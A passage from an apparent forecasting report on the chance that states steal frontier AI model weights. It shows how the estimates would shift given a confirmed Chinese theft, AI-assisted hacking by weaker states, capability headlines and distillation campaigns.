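A confirmed theft would have the largest effect. If China were found to have stolen a frontier model during the window, its contribution to the three-year total would rise from 0.15 to 0.38. It would not reach 1, because China might have reached the frontier without the theft. The estimates for other states should rise too, since the theft would show that the defences can fail, though the victim would presumably fix the weakness the thief had used.

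Better hacking by weaker states would be a more gradual change, and it may have started. Riley (2026), *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, covers September 2026 findings from Anthropic which suggest that hacking skill is becoming less scarce. If the yearly chance of success doubled for North Korea, Iran and the middle powers, the three-year total would rise from 0.32 to about 0.41. Most of the increase would come from the middle powers, since North Korea and Iran would still lack chips.

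Headlines about Chinese models are a poor reason to lower the estimated chance that states would lack the capability without theft, and an assessor should wait for private tests before doing so. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley by matching the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A month later, CAISI's tests put the same model about six months behind the frontier.

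An apparent end to the distillation campaigns would be harder to interpret. If Chinese companies seemed to stop collecting outputs from American models and still kept pace, they might have improved their own research, found a better way to hide the collection, or received stolen weights. An unusually close resemblance between a new Chinese model and an unreleased American one would suggest theft, but only the American developer could see it.
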